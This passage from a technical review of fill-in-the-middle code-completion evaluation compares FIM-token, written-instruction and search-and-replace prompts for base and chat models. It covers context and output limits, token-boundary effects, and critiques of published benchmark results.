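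Zhang and colleagues used the same context limit for all formats within each benchmark: 8,000 tokens on CrossCodeEval, RepoEval and CrossCodeLongEval, and 32,000 on ExecRepoBench. SAFIM problems appeared in full. This works well for a base model and its chat version, which normally share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but less well across model families. Code averages about three to four characters per token, so an 8,000-token limit counted with each model's own tokenizer could give one model 24,000 characters of code and another 32,000.

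The evaluator should therefore set the limit in characters or lines, cut the text once, and give every model the same shortened text. Cutting between lines is best, because a mid-line cut leaves a fragment that can look like an error. The limit must be low enough for the model whose tokenizer produces the most tokens.

The code nearest the gap is usually the most useful, so evaluators should cut from the beginning of the prefix and the end of the suffix. Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) did this in *REPOFORMER*, keeping the last 1,024 tokens of the prefix and the first 512 of the suffix. They also kept the first 512 tokens of the material from other files. Cutting the start of a file can remove its imports, which are often there and show what libraries the missing code can use. An evaluator may want to keep those lines, but must then keep them in every format.

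Wu and colleagues found that up to 80% of searches for code in other files didn't improve the answers of common code models, and that many made the answers worse. If extra context hurts one model more than another, the amount of context can affect their ranking even when both get the same text. Running the comparison with and without code from other files would reveal this.

The shared limit also has to fit the longest format. Suppose a problem has a 600-token prefix and a 400-token suffix, and prompts are limited to 1,300 tokens. The FIM-token prompt has 1,003 tokens, including three FIM tokens. A prompt with 150 tokens of written instructions has 1,150, and a search-and-replace prompt with 250 tokens of instructions has 1,250, so all three fit. But instructed prefix feeding, the SAFIM format that shows the whole file and then repeats the prefix, exceeds the limit because it has 600 + 400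 + 600 = 1,600 tokens, plus about 10 for its placeholder and short instruction.

Suppose four prompts share a 600-token prefix and a limit of 1,300 tokens, but one repeats the prefix and needs 1,610 tokens, which is 310 too many. Software that shortens each prompt separately could cut 155 tokens from both copies of the prefix, leaving 445. The model would then receive about a quarter less of the prefix than with the other formats, and might score lower for that reason alone. The evaluator should either raise the limit to 1,610 tokens or shorten the prefix to 445 tokens in all four prompts. In general, a prompt with P prefix tokens, S suffix tokens and h tokens of instructions and labels fits a limit of B tokens if P + S + h ≤ B, or if 2P + S + h ≤ B when it repeats the prefix.

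This problem may have affected the SAFIM results. Gong and colleagues argue that prompt length didn't bias their comparison, because most problems have fewer than 6,000 characters and every model could take at least 2,048 tokens. At three to four characters per token, 6,000 characters fit, at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. But if half of that text is prefix, repeating it raises the total to 2,250 to 3,000 tokens, too many for the models with the smallest limits. Lost context could therefore be one reason some of them did badly with instructed prefix feeding.

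### Leaving room for the answer

Applying the same limit on output length to every format can still favor one of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 tokens per reply. A model prompted with FIM tokens can use all 256 for the missing code, but in a search-and-replace reply the surrounding code takes up some of them. The editable region has ten lines besides the marker, and a reply can include them in both the copied passage and its replacement, for a total of 20 lines.

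According to CrossCodeEval's published statistics, its Python prompts average 939 tokens and 91 lines, or about 10 tokens per line, so the copied lines take about 207 tokens. The marker and the lines that separate the parts of the reply might take another 30, which leaves about 20 for the answer. The average Python answer has 13 tokens and would just fit, but a function body usually wouldn't. The model may copy fewer than ten lines, and the format's good results suggest that models often did.

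Reaching the limit also hurts search-and-replace more. The paper's extraction program returns an empty answer if it can't find the line that closes the replacement. A search-and-replace reply that reaches the limit before that line gets no credit, even if the missing code is complete and correct, whereas a FIM-token output that reaches the limit may still pass after trimming. The limit is thus more likely to have lowered search-and-replace's scores than to have produced its gains over written instructions.

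It is fairer to give every format the same allowance for the missing code, and then add the tokens the format itself requires. In this example, the limit would have to be about 490 tokens to allow 256 tokens of new code with search-and-replace. The evaluator should also report how many replies reached the limit in each format and rerun a sample with the limit doubled. If the scores hardly change, the original limit was high enough.

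Reasoning models need a separate rule because they write out intermediate steps before the answer. If those steps count toward a 256-token limit, the model may reach the limit without returning an answer. Some of the reasoning models Zhang and colleagues tested did well. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, got 44.6% exact match on CrossCodeEval with written instructions, which would be hard to explain if its reasoning had counted toward the limit. But companies' interfaces may treat reasoning differently, so the evaluator should set separate limits for reasoning and the answer where possible, and count empty replies separately from wrong ones.

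### Checking that the formats allow the same answers

Two prompts can contain the same information but set different tasks if one format allows answers that the other doesn't. For instance, Zhang and colleagues made CrossCodeEval-Flex from CrossCodeEval by introducing errors within five lines of the gap, so the model has to repair the surrounding code as well as supply what is missing. In one C# example, one line has its characters scrambled and another has `profile var` instead of `var profile`.

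| Model and format | Exact match (%) | Edit similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base, FIM tokens | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chat, search-and-replace | 14.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, FIM tokens | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 chat, search-and-replace | 24.5 | 67.4 |

On the original benchmark, the Qwen base model leads its chat version by 57.1% to 44.4% exact match with the same two prompt formats, so the errors in the surrounding code reverse the ranking. But an answer to a FIM-token prompt only fills the gap, so those errors remain even if the base model writes the missing code perfectly. Scores of zero for two strong models suggest that the reference answer includes the repaired lines, in which case no FIM-token answer could match it.

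The experiment supports the paper's point that an editing format can fix errors near the gap, which matters to anyone designing a programming tool. It isn't evidence that chat models are better at inferring missing code from damaged surrounding code, because the base models had no way to make the repairs. A chat model given written instructions would have been in nearly the same position, since all three wordings forbid changes to the existing code. Even the published search-and-replace prompt includes an instruction to keep all other code "exactly as is". If the Flex runs used that prompt, the chat models could succeed only by violating this instruction.

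To compare the models themselves, the evaluator has to permit the same answers from both. One way is to score only the missing code and ignore any repairs. Another is to widen the gap in the FIM-token prompt to cover the damaged lines, so that both models can rewrite the same region. The prompt would then also need to show those lines in a comment, so that the base model doesn't lose the information in them.

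Running tests instead of comparing text also makes the comparison fairer, because code in the gap can sometimes compensate for an error elsewhere. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) studied completion after faulty code, using partial programs with altered operators and real submissions to programming contests. Suppose the return line of `mean_above` wrongly divides by `len(values)` instead of `len(kept)`. A model that can only fill the gap could write `kept = values = [v for v in values if v > floor]`, which makes the two lengths equal. The function would then return the right result and pass its tests, although the answer would fail exact match.

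## Writing prompts with special tokens, for base and chat models

With a FIM-token prompt, the evaluator has almost no wording to choose, but the prompt has to match the format used in the model's training exactly. A wrong marker or a stray line break makes the model score badly without causing an error message, so the evaluator may blame the model instead of the prompt.

### Building the prompt

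The evaluator should start with the developer's usage example, which normally gives the FIM tokens and their order. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the markers are named after the prefix, suffix and middle. In DeepSeek-Coder, they are named begin, hole and end, and the hole marker goes between the prefix and the suffix. Both examples use PSM order, as did the earlier FIM-token prompt for `mean_above`.

Bavarian and colleagues tokenized the prefix and suffix separately and then joined them with the markers, so that no marker could merge with the text beside it. They also began each prompt with the end-of-text token, which had separated documents in training, and this slightly improved the scores.

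The prompt should contain only the spaces and line breaks that are in the file. The suffix marker comes immediately after the last character of the prefix, unlike in the earlier example. An extra line break there would become part of the prefix, as if the gap came after a blank line.

Before running the benchmark, the evaluator should convert one finished prompt to token numbers and inspect them. Each marker should appear exactly once, as a single number that matches the tokenizer's list of special tokens. The tokenizer splits any marker it doesn't recognize into several ordinary tokens, such as a bracket, some letters and an underscore. Converting the numbers back to text should reproduce every space and line break. These checks catch software that strips whitespace next to special tokens or adds a second start-of-text token.

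### Choosing the order of prefix and suffix

SPM prompts come in two layouts. The simpler one has the suffix marker and suffix, then the prefix marker and prefix, then the middle marker. Bavarian and colleagues used a different one, in which the first two markers stand together and the prefix comes last:

```
(token: the prefix follows)(token: the suffix follows)
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
(token: the middle follows)
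def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
```

No marker separates the prefix from the answer. This layout is the same as a PSM document with an empty prefix. Random cutting sometimes produces such documents, so a model trained only on PSM has occasionally seen this layout.

To test how much the order matters, Bavarian and colleagues trained three models with 844 million parameters each, one on PSM, one on SPM and one on an equal mix of the two. They evaluated the models on HumanEval Infilling, which removes code from the solutions to hand-written Python problems. One version removes a single line, and another removes everything between two randomly chosen characters. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed the tests.

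| Training | Single line, PSM prompt | Single line, SPM prompt | Random span, PSM prompt | Random span, SPM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | 61.6 | 62.2 | 39.7 | 42.0 |
| PSM only | 58.3 | 62.5 | 36.2 | 27.4 |
| SPM only | 2.3 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 38.6 |

The model trained only on SPM looks almost incapable of filling gaps when given a PSM prompt, although it does about as well as the others in its own format. An evaluator who doesn't know which order the developer used in training should therefore try both orders on a few dozen problems.

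Models trained on both orders did slightly better with SPM at every size tested. The researchers think this is because the prefix and the answer form one continuous text under SPM, whereas under PSM the model first has to find where the prefix stopped. But the model trained only on PSM did worse with SPM on random spans, which often begin in the middle of a token, though it did better with SPM on single lines.

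### Gaps that begin inside a token

A tokenizer can split the same characters differently depending on what comes after them. In the Python line `def main():`, many tokenizers treat `():` as one token. If a prompt stops just before the colon, it ends with a different token, `()`. A colon rarely follows that token in the training data, because the tokenizer would normally have used the longer one. The model therefore gives the colon a low probability, even though it is the correct next character.

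In code, a punctuation mark often ends inside a longer token, so a prompt that stops there splits the token. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens across six programming languages. The rate was 50% to 68% for six of the seven tokenizers they tested, and 16% to 33% for Gemma's. They then asked models to repeat a text and supplied the beginning of the repetition, stopping inside a token. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the prompt stopped at a token boundary, and larger models did no better. These prompts had no FIM tokens, so the drop may be smaller for a model trained on broken tokens.

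Whether a model has had that practice depends on how its developer cut the training documents. Bavarian and colleagues compared models trained on documents cut between lines, between tokens and between any two characters. All three solved 55% to 59% of single-line gaps, but on random spans they scored 1.5%, 10.2% and 32.1% respectively. Two models that perform similarly on whole lines can perform very differently when a programmer's cursor is in the middle of a word.

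Indentation can cause the same problem. Many tokenizers attach one space to the front of the next word, so the four spaces before `kept` in `mean_above` become one token of three spaces, followed by a token that combines the last space with `kept`. If the prefix ends with all four spaces, the model has to start its answer with `kept` without a space, which is a less usual token. The evaluator can avoid this by ending the prefix at the line break and letting the model write the indentation. The other formats then need the same change, and the scoring program must not add the indentation again.

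Broken tokens are hardest to handle when the answer directly follows the prefix, as in plain text or the SPM layout above. In PSM and the simpler SPM layout, a marker shows where the break is. This probably explains why SPM can score higher than PSM on whole lines but lower on random spans, as it does for CodeLlama-13B in figures collected by Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2024) in *Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens*.

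One remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model begin its output with the removed characters. Xu and colleagues got mixed results from it, while a more exact method, which considers every sequence of tokens that could produce the prompt's text, raised accuracy on their repetition task to 100%. Ren and colleagues point out that token healing also doesn't help at the other end of the gap, where the answer may have to stop inside a token to join the suffix.

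Their own method, FIM-SE, trains the model to write whole lines so that it never has to produce part of a token. Suppose the cursor in `mean_above` is in the middle of the word `values`, and only the letters `ues` are missing. The prompt keeps the incomplete line apart from the rest of the file and uses two more markers to give its beginning and end:

```
(token: the prefix follows)
def mean_above(values, floor):
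    # mean of the values greater than floor
(token: the suffix follows)
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
(token: the answer starts with)
    kept = [v for v in val
(token: the answer ends with)
 if v > floor]
(token: the middle follows)
```

The model writes the complete line. A program then checks that the line has the required beginning and end, removes both, and inserts the remaining `ues` into the file. On random spans, FIM-SE raised CodeLlama-13B's score from 63.6% with the ordinary PSM prompt to 72.4%, and StarCoder-15B's from 66.4% to 67.7%. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the FIM-SE models were trained on 20 billion more tokens than the original models. The check rejected 9.4% of StarCoder-15B's answers and 18.7% of those from the 1-billion-parameter version.

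FIM-SE works only for models trained on it, so an evaluator can't apply it to existing models that weren't. The simplest solution is to use gaps that begin and end at line breaks. If the product being tested has to complete half-written words, the evaluator should also include gaps that split words, but report their scores separately.

### Base models without FIM tokens

A base model that never trained on FIM tokens needs a plain-text prompt. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* compared the prefix alone with a prompt that puts the suffix first, then two line breaks, then the prefix:

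```
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)

def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
```

The file is now in the wrong order, but the name `kept` is visible and the model can still continue from the last line. This prompt consistently gave better results than the prefix alone, so the study used it for every model without FIM training. PSM wouldn't work as plain text because the prompt would end with the suffix, so the model would continue from the end of the file.

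The clearest evidence of how well this works comes from two 1-billion-parameter models that the researchers trained on the same data, one left to right and the other with ordinary FIM cuts. On SAFIM, the left-to-right model scored 26.5 on blocks of statements, 31.0 on control expressions and 48.1 on library calls, compared with 28.2, 36.1 and 56.1 for the FIM-trained model. With the plain-text prompt, the left-to-right model came within two points on blocks but fell eight points short on library calls. Some of its success may come from problems that don't need the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues noticed that models without FIM training could fill a fair number of single-line gaps for that reason.

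The same study gave every FIM-trained model a PSM prompt, which makes at least one comparison doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted in plain text, scored 39.9 on blocks, while CodeLlama-7B scored 34.7 with PSM. But in the earlier SAFIM experiment, CodeLlama-13B scored four times as high with SPM as with PSM, so CodeLlama-7B might have outscored Llama-3.1-8B if it had been given an SPM prompt.

### Whether a chat model should get FIM tokens

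With an open chat model, an evaluator can send a prompt containing FIM tokens without the chat template. Zhang and colleagues regard FIM tokens as unusable with chat models because the template conflicts with them, which is true when a company's interface adds the template automatically.

Chang and colleagues did so, using chat templates only for tasks with written instructions. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three of DeepSeek-Coder on three benchmarks: SAFIM, the single-line version of HumanEval Infilling (1,033 gaps), and 2,557 single-line gaps they made from ClassEval, a set of hand-written Python classes. They scored ClassEval by exact match and the other two by pass@1. Each cell gives the base model's score, then the chat model's.

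| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.70 → 57.38 | 84.2 → 80.1 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 62.0 → 24.1 | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 67.8 → 47.0 | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 |
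| DeepSeek 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.26 → 11.02 | 79.9 → 79.5 |

The chat version did worse in 18 of the 21 comparisons. The two largest drops on HumanEval Infilling, for the smaller DeepSeek models, are unreliable because the paper also counts the problems that only one version solved, and the chat versions solved more of these. On SAFIM, the counts roughly agree with the scores. The paper prints one generic template for both families, but the base scores suggest the team used the right markers for each. For example, DeepSeek 33B scored 64.3 on SAFIM, close to the 66.1 implied by the benchmark's original paper.

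Chang and colleagues call the drop an "instruction-tuning tax" and conclude that learning to follow instructions weakens a model's ability to fill gaps. The chat models may instead have kept the ability but responded badly to a format that was little used in their post-training. For a product with a fixed FIM-token prompt, only the scores matter, but someone studying the effects of post-training needs to distinguish between the two explanations.

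DeepSeek 33B is the most informative case because its chat version matches the base model on both single-line benchmarks but solves only 11% of SAFIM, where many answers take several lines. The single-line results show that the chat version can still use FIM tokens and the code on both sides of a gap. A failure to stop after writing the right code would explain this pattern better than a general loss of infilling ability or complete unfamiliarity with the tokens, neither of which fits.

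The failed answers support this explanation. Two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failures from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models into four categories: extra code, stray text such as explanations, misplaced special tokens, and wrong or incomplete code.

| Surplus code, as a share of sampled failures | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 10% | 58% |
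| DeepSeek 6.7B, HumanEval Infilling | 42% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, ClassEval lines | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 22% | 22% |
| Qwen 7B, HumanEval Infilling | 10% | 48% |
| Qwen 7B, ClassEval lines | 2% | 4% |

Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives each kind of failure as a share of all problems. On SAFIM, the DeepSeek base model failed 39.7% of the problems, and 90% of its sampled failures were wrong or incomplete code, or about 36% of all problems. The chat model failed 76.4%, but only 42% of its sampled failures were of this kind, or about 32% of all problems. Surplus code rose from about 4% of all problems to 44%, enough to account for the whole drop. The estimate is rough because the samples are small and an answer with surplus code may also contain a mistake, but it suggests that the chat model lost most of its points by writing too much.

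Cleaning up the outputs may also have lowered some models' scores. Chang and colleagues stripped extra whitespace from the answers, mainly because of DeepSeek-Coder, and acknowledge they may not have caught every formatting problem. Stripping the indentation from the first line of a Python block can break a correct answer.

Their experiment with 12 partly tuned versions of Qwen 7B gives the best evidence for a real loss. On ClassEval lines, all 12 scored below the base model's 79.9, and the scores declined steadily to 77.1 by the end. The same versions had erratic scores on SAFIM, where four of them beat the base model. Averaged over all three benchmarks, infilling scores fell by about 2% in both stages of tuning, much less than for most of the official chat models. However, the researchers note that their public data set is far smaller than what companies use.

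For left-to-right completion, Chang and colleagues gave all the models unfinished functions with comments describing what to write, and the chat versions won all 14 comparisons. The missing chat template can't be the main problem, since these prompts had no chat template either. The comments may have helped the chat models, which have had more practice at acting on descriptions.

Differences between the two families suggest that practice with FIM during post-training helps chat models keep the skill. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* reports that Qwen2.5-Coder's post-training included FIM examples. Qwen's chat models lost at most 12.3 points on SAFIM, while DeepSeek's lost at least 20.7. Two families are too few to prove that the practice caused the difference.

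Training the chat model briefly on FIM examples would test more directly whether it has lost the skill. Bavarian and colleagues needed 50 billion tokens of fine-tuning to bring a model without FIM training up to the level of one that had it from the start, so a chat model that recovered its base version's score after a few thousand examples could hardly have relearned the skill from nothing. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favors a modest loss of ability combined with a larger problem of format and stopping.

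An evaluator should include FIM tokens among the candidate prompts for an open chat model whose base version was trained on FIM, because they can work much better than a written request. Qwen 7B's chat version scored 61.9 on HumanEval Infilling with FIM tokens. In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, it scored only 20.8 with a written prompt on a sample of the same benchmark that omitted the functions' descriptions. The sample wasn't much harder for the base model, which scored 76.0 on it with FIM tokens.

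### Models that take instructions inside a FIM prompt

The same study introduced IFIM, which adds an instruction section to the FIM prompt. For `mean_above`, the instruction might be "keep only the values above the floor". The researchers took about 123,000 code samples, removed one to three lines from each and had GPT-4.1 describe the missing lines. They then fine-tuned the base versions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to fill the gaps, using a rare existing token to mark the instruction.

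When given instructions, the best IFIM versions solved 93.6% (DeepSeek) and 95.8% (Qwen) of the 312 HumanEval gaps. The base models solved 84.6% and 91.0% when the same instruction appeared as a comment at the end of the prefix. Without instructions, these IFIM versions did at least as well as the base models. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't have to damage infilling, at least when the training examples are themselves FIM prompts. But this training was much narrower than a chat model's, since every instruction described a few missing lines of code.

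The format of the training data made a large difference for Qwen. On 256 gaps from real code repositories, without instructions, the base model solved 10.2%. After fine-tuning on the raw version of the same data, it solved 0.8%, although its HumanEval score didn't change. The best IFIM version solved 13.7%. DeepSeek's score barely changed after the raw fine-tuning, going from 7.4% to 7.0%.

The position of the instruction also matters. Placing it between the prefix and suffix, or between the suffix and the middle marker, worked for both models. Placing it before the prefix cut Qwen's HumanEval score to 78.2% with instructions and 60.3% without them, both well below the base model. As with any other FIM prompt, an evaluator testing an IFIM model should use the order the model was trained on.

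Most of the gain from an instruction doesn't depend on IFIM training, so the base model should get the instruction too. For the Qwen base model, adding the instruction as a comment raised the HumanEval score from 76.0% to 91.0%, while IFIM training added less than five points.

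## Writing natural-language prompts for chat models

When a company's interface adds the chat template automatically, an evaluator can't use bare fill-in-the-middle (FIM) token prompts like those of Chang and colleagues and has to write the task as a request instead. The layout of that request often changes a model's score by more than ten points, and in one case changed it by 43.

### Why FIM tokens and chat templates conflict

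A FIM-trained model has learned to write the missing code directly after the FIM-token prompt, but a chat template inserts its own tokens between the two. The model then has to continue from the start of a reply, where it has been post-trained to explain things or present code in a Markdown block. Its training data probably had no FIM tokens inside chat messages, unless the developer added such examples. Some interfaces also convert special tokens in a message into ordinary text, so that users can't imitate the template's markers.

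Developers can remove the conflict between fill-in-the-middle (FIM) tokens and the chat format by training on both together. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes some training examples with FIM tokens inside chat messages and others in a search-and-replace format. Search-and-replace worked better at the same scale, but the FIM examples mean that FIM tokens can work in a chat. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, also lists gap filling under chat use in its guide to Qwen3-Coder. An evaluator should look for a documented format like this before writing a new prompt.

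### Ways to ask for the missing code

Zhang and colleagues wrote three versions of a plain request. The first is a direct instruction, which in shortened form would be:

```
You complete code. Write only the code that belongs between the
prefix and the suffix. Do not repeat or change the existing code.
Match its indentation and put your answer in a code block.
```

The dialogue version presents the same job as helping a colleague:

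```
You are in a code review. A developer's file has a gap in the middle.
Work out what should connect the two sides, and reply with only that.
```

The slot template describes the answer as one part of a sum:

```
You fill in code templates. Treat the prefix and suffix as fixed.
PREFIX + your code + SUFFIX = the complete file
```

All three prompts are lists of rules with the same labeled sections for the prefix, the suffix and code from other files. They differ in tone more than in structure, so picking the best of the three tests only a small range of possible prompts.

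A worked example can replace many of these rules by showing the model what an answer looks like. The one-shot prompt that Gong and colleagues designed for chat models begins with a tiny program that adds two numbers. Adapted to `mean_above`, it would look like this:

```
a, b = map(int, input().split())
(gap)
print(c)
Missing code: c = a + b

def mean_above(values, floor):
    # mean of the values greater than floor
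(gap)
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
Missing code:
```

The choice of examples matters because they can show a model what is hard to explain in a rule. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' suggestions inside a programmer's editor, where the gap a model has to fill often begins partway through a line. One example in its prompt starts its answer after `this.result +=`, and another starts in the middle of the word `enumerate`. Both show the model that it should continue a broken line.

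They also tried asking the model to begin its answer by repeating a little of the prefix and end it by repeating a little of the suffix. A program then deleted the repeated text. For the gap in `mean_above`, the model would write the comment, the missing line and the return statement, and the program would keep only the missing line.

The test covered nine models and four prompt layouts on 1,640 gaps from HumanEval Infilling, each a random span of code. Repetition raised the score in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and layout. With the prefix-first layout, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 56.1% to 73.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder chat model rose from 16.9% to 56.3%. Random spans probably exaggerate the benefit, because they often begin inside a token, and a model that starts its answer a little earlier can write the whole token.

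Search-and-replace takes the idea further. The prompt shows the whole file with a comment marking the gap, and the model replies with an edit:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    # mean of the values greater than floor
    /* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
=======
    # mean of the values greater than floor
    kept = [v for v in values if v > floor]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
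>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The lines of symbols are ordinary text, so they don't interfere with the chat template. They imitate the markers version-control software uses for conflicting edits to a file. A standard patch, the usual format for recording changes to code, identifies the lines to change by number, and language models often count lines wrongly. Search-and-replace avoids this problem because it identifies lines by their content, but it makes the reply longer and requires the model to copy text accurately.

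### How much search-and-replace changed the scores

Zhang and colleagues compared written instructions with search-and-replace on more than 20 chat models from 2024 and 2025. Of their five benchmarks, SAFIM and ExecRepoBench mostly run tests, while CrossCodeEval, RepoEval and CrossCodeLongEval compare the answer with the reference text. All the models used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, so chance had almost no effect on the results. Each score for written instructions is the best of the three versions. The table gives the SAFIM average and the CrossCodeEval exact match, in percent, for eight of the models.

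| Chat model | SAFIM, instructions | SAFIM, search-and-replace | CrossCodeEval, instructions | CrossCodeEval, search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0 | 73.7 | 39.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38.5 | 54.4 | 23.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6 | 73.8 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.0 | 74.4 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| o3-mini | 35.8 | 69.7 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
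| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.0 | 58.3 | 49.6 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.8 | 19.8 | 43.8 | 6.8 |

On SAFIM, the search-and-replace format raised the average score of each of the 19 off-the-shelf chat models from companies other than Google, but lowered the average score of each of the four Gemini models. On CrossCodeEval, it raised the exact-match score of 18 of those 19 models. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gained 9.5 points on SAFIM but hardly changed on CrossCodeEval. So a format that helps a model on one benchmark may not help it on another.

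The choice of prompt strongly affected the comparison between DeepSeek-V3's base and chat versions. On SAFIM, the base version scored 79.6 with FIM tokens. The chat version scored 19.6 points lower with written instructions, but only 5.9 points lower with search-and-replace. On CrossCodeEval, where the base version scored 61.9, the same change of prompt reduced the gap from 22.9 points to 5.8. The prompt therefore accounted for about 70% of the apparent loss on SAFIM and 75% on CrossCodeEval. The rest could be a real loss of ability, but a better prompt might reduce it further. The Qwen2.5-Coder chat model, for example, did better on SAFIM with bare FIM tokens than with search-and-replace.

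The apparent advantage of chat models on ExecRepoBench is hard to trust. DeepSeek-V3's chat version scored 61.8 with search-and-replace, while the base version scored 36.5 with FIM tokens. But the Qwen2.5-Coder base models score strangely low on this benchmark at every size. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 22.0 and the 32-billion version only 25.7, although the larger model scored twice as high on SAFIM. A model 64 times as large should have a bigger lead if the benchmark measures coding skill, so something else, perhaps a failure to stop at the end of the gap, was probably holding the base models back.

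### Models that break the format

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SAFIM with written instructions, but its score fell 43 points with search-and-replace. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Gemini's trouble with the marker and with exact copying. In their example, which comes from a Gemini 1.5 model, the search passage and the replacement contain the same code, and neither has the marker.

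The scoring program counts only what the replacement adds to the search passage as the answer, so if the two passages are identical, the answer is empty. The model could have written the right code in both places and still scored zero. The low scores therefore measure how well Gemini follows this format and are weak evidence of whether it can fill gaps.

The researchers suggest that Gemini's post-training fitted it too closely to other formats, but they don't test this. Chi and colleagues' results suggest that the problem isn't limited to one scoring program. All three combinations in which repeating the surrounding code lowered the score involved Gemini 1.5 models. With one layout, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 56.2% to 25.9%. But even that model doesn't always have the problem, since it gained more than 15 points from search-and-replace on ExecRepoBench. Newer Gemini models may also behave differently.

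Zhang and colleagues reported the Gemini models' scores in an appendix rather than in the main tables. Readers who see only the main tables will think the format works more reliably than it does.

### Training a model on one format

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 20,000 search-and-replace examples, mixed with 60,000 general programming questions and answers. They report that the resulting model, SRI-Coder-32B, scores 69.9 on SAFIM with search-and-replace and 9.8 with written instructions. The search-and-replace score is almost the same as the base model's 70.0 with FIM tokens, but the four category scores they give for it average 68.9, so the true figure is probably a point lower. On CrossCodeEval, SRI-Coder-32B's exact match is 57.6% with search-and-replace and 11.3% with written instructions.

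An evaluator who tried only written instructions would conclude that SRI-Coder can barely fill gaps. The model may never have learned to answer written gap-filling requests, because its training started from the base model, not the chat model, and the researchers had removed code-completion tasks from the general questions. Its poor results with written instructions therefore don't show that training on one format ruined its performance on the other, even though the official chat model scores 38.5 on SAFIM with them. Testing the base model with the same instructions would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

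The base model is slightly ahead of SRI-Coder in all four SAFIM categories, although the paper states that SRI-Coder beats it on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the five benchmarks, SRI-Coder leads by about eight points, but seven of those come from ExecRepoBench, where the base model's score is suspiciously low. The experiment does show that a small amount of training can bring a model that answers in a chat format up to about the level of its base model with FIM tokens.

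This works less well for small models, which are worse at copying and editing the passage in one reply. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of SRI-Coder scored 25.3 on SAFIM, almost ten points below its base model's score with FIM tokens.

Written requests can also work well after enough training. Ahmad and colleagues used a direct instruction to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder models on about a million gaps in Python functions. On the Python part of SAFIM, the 32-billion-parameter chat model's score rose from 30.2 to 49.3 with trimming and from 10.2 to 48.2 without it, so the training had mostly taught the model where to stop. The base model reached 49.5 after the same training, so the chat model's earlier post-training does not seem to have lastingly harmed its ability to fill gaps.

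### Why search-and-replace helps

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that search-and-replace resembles the records of code changes that models see in pretraining, whereas a conversational request for code is less familiar. To test this, they used the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base model to measure the perplexity of the correct answers to 1,000 CrossCodeEval problems under each format. Perplexity was 3.89 with search-and-replace, 4.98 with the slot template, 5.42 with the direct instruction and 6.15 with the dialogue. The model therefore gave each correct token a typical probability of about 26% with search-and-replace and 16% to 20% with the others.

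The test supports the idea that search-and-replace makes the right answer easier to predict, but it doesn't show why. The researchers didn't measure how many code changes the training data contained or compare models that had seen different amounts. The lower perplexity could also come from the layout. In a replacement, the lines before the gap may come directly before the answer, while in a plain request the suffix and a new code block separate them. The test also used only a base model, although the theory is about chat models. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives the same explanation for its own results, also as a likely but untested cause.

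The other explanation is that small errors compound. If a written request is less precise than an ideal one, the model gives each correct token a slightly lower probability. Writing εₜ for the share lost at token t, the probability of an answer with L tokens is

P(answer | request) = P(answer | ideal request) × (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_L)

If every token loses 1% of its probability, a 13-token answer keeps 88% of its original probability and a 100-token answer keeps 37%. The paper concludes that producing one specific program from an imprecise request is "practically impossible".

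This argument has several problems. It applies equally to search-and-replace, which also begins with written instructions and needs a longer reply. It would explain the difference only if search-and-replace lost less probability per token, which is what needs explaining. Greedy decoding produces the right token as long as no other token is more probable, so a small loss of probability usually doesn't change the output. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Claude 4 Sonnet's results on CrossCodeEval, where it matched the reference answer exactly on 57.5% of problems when given written instructions.

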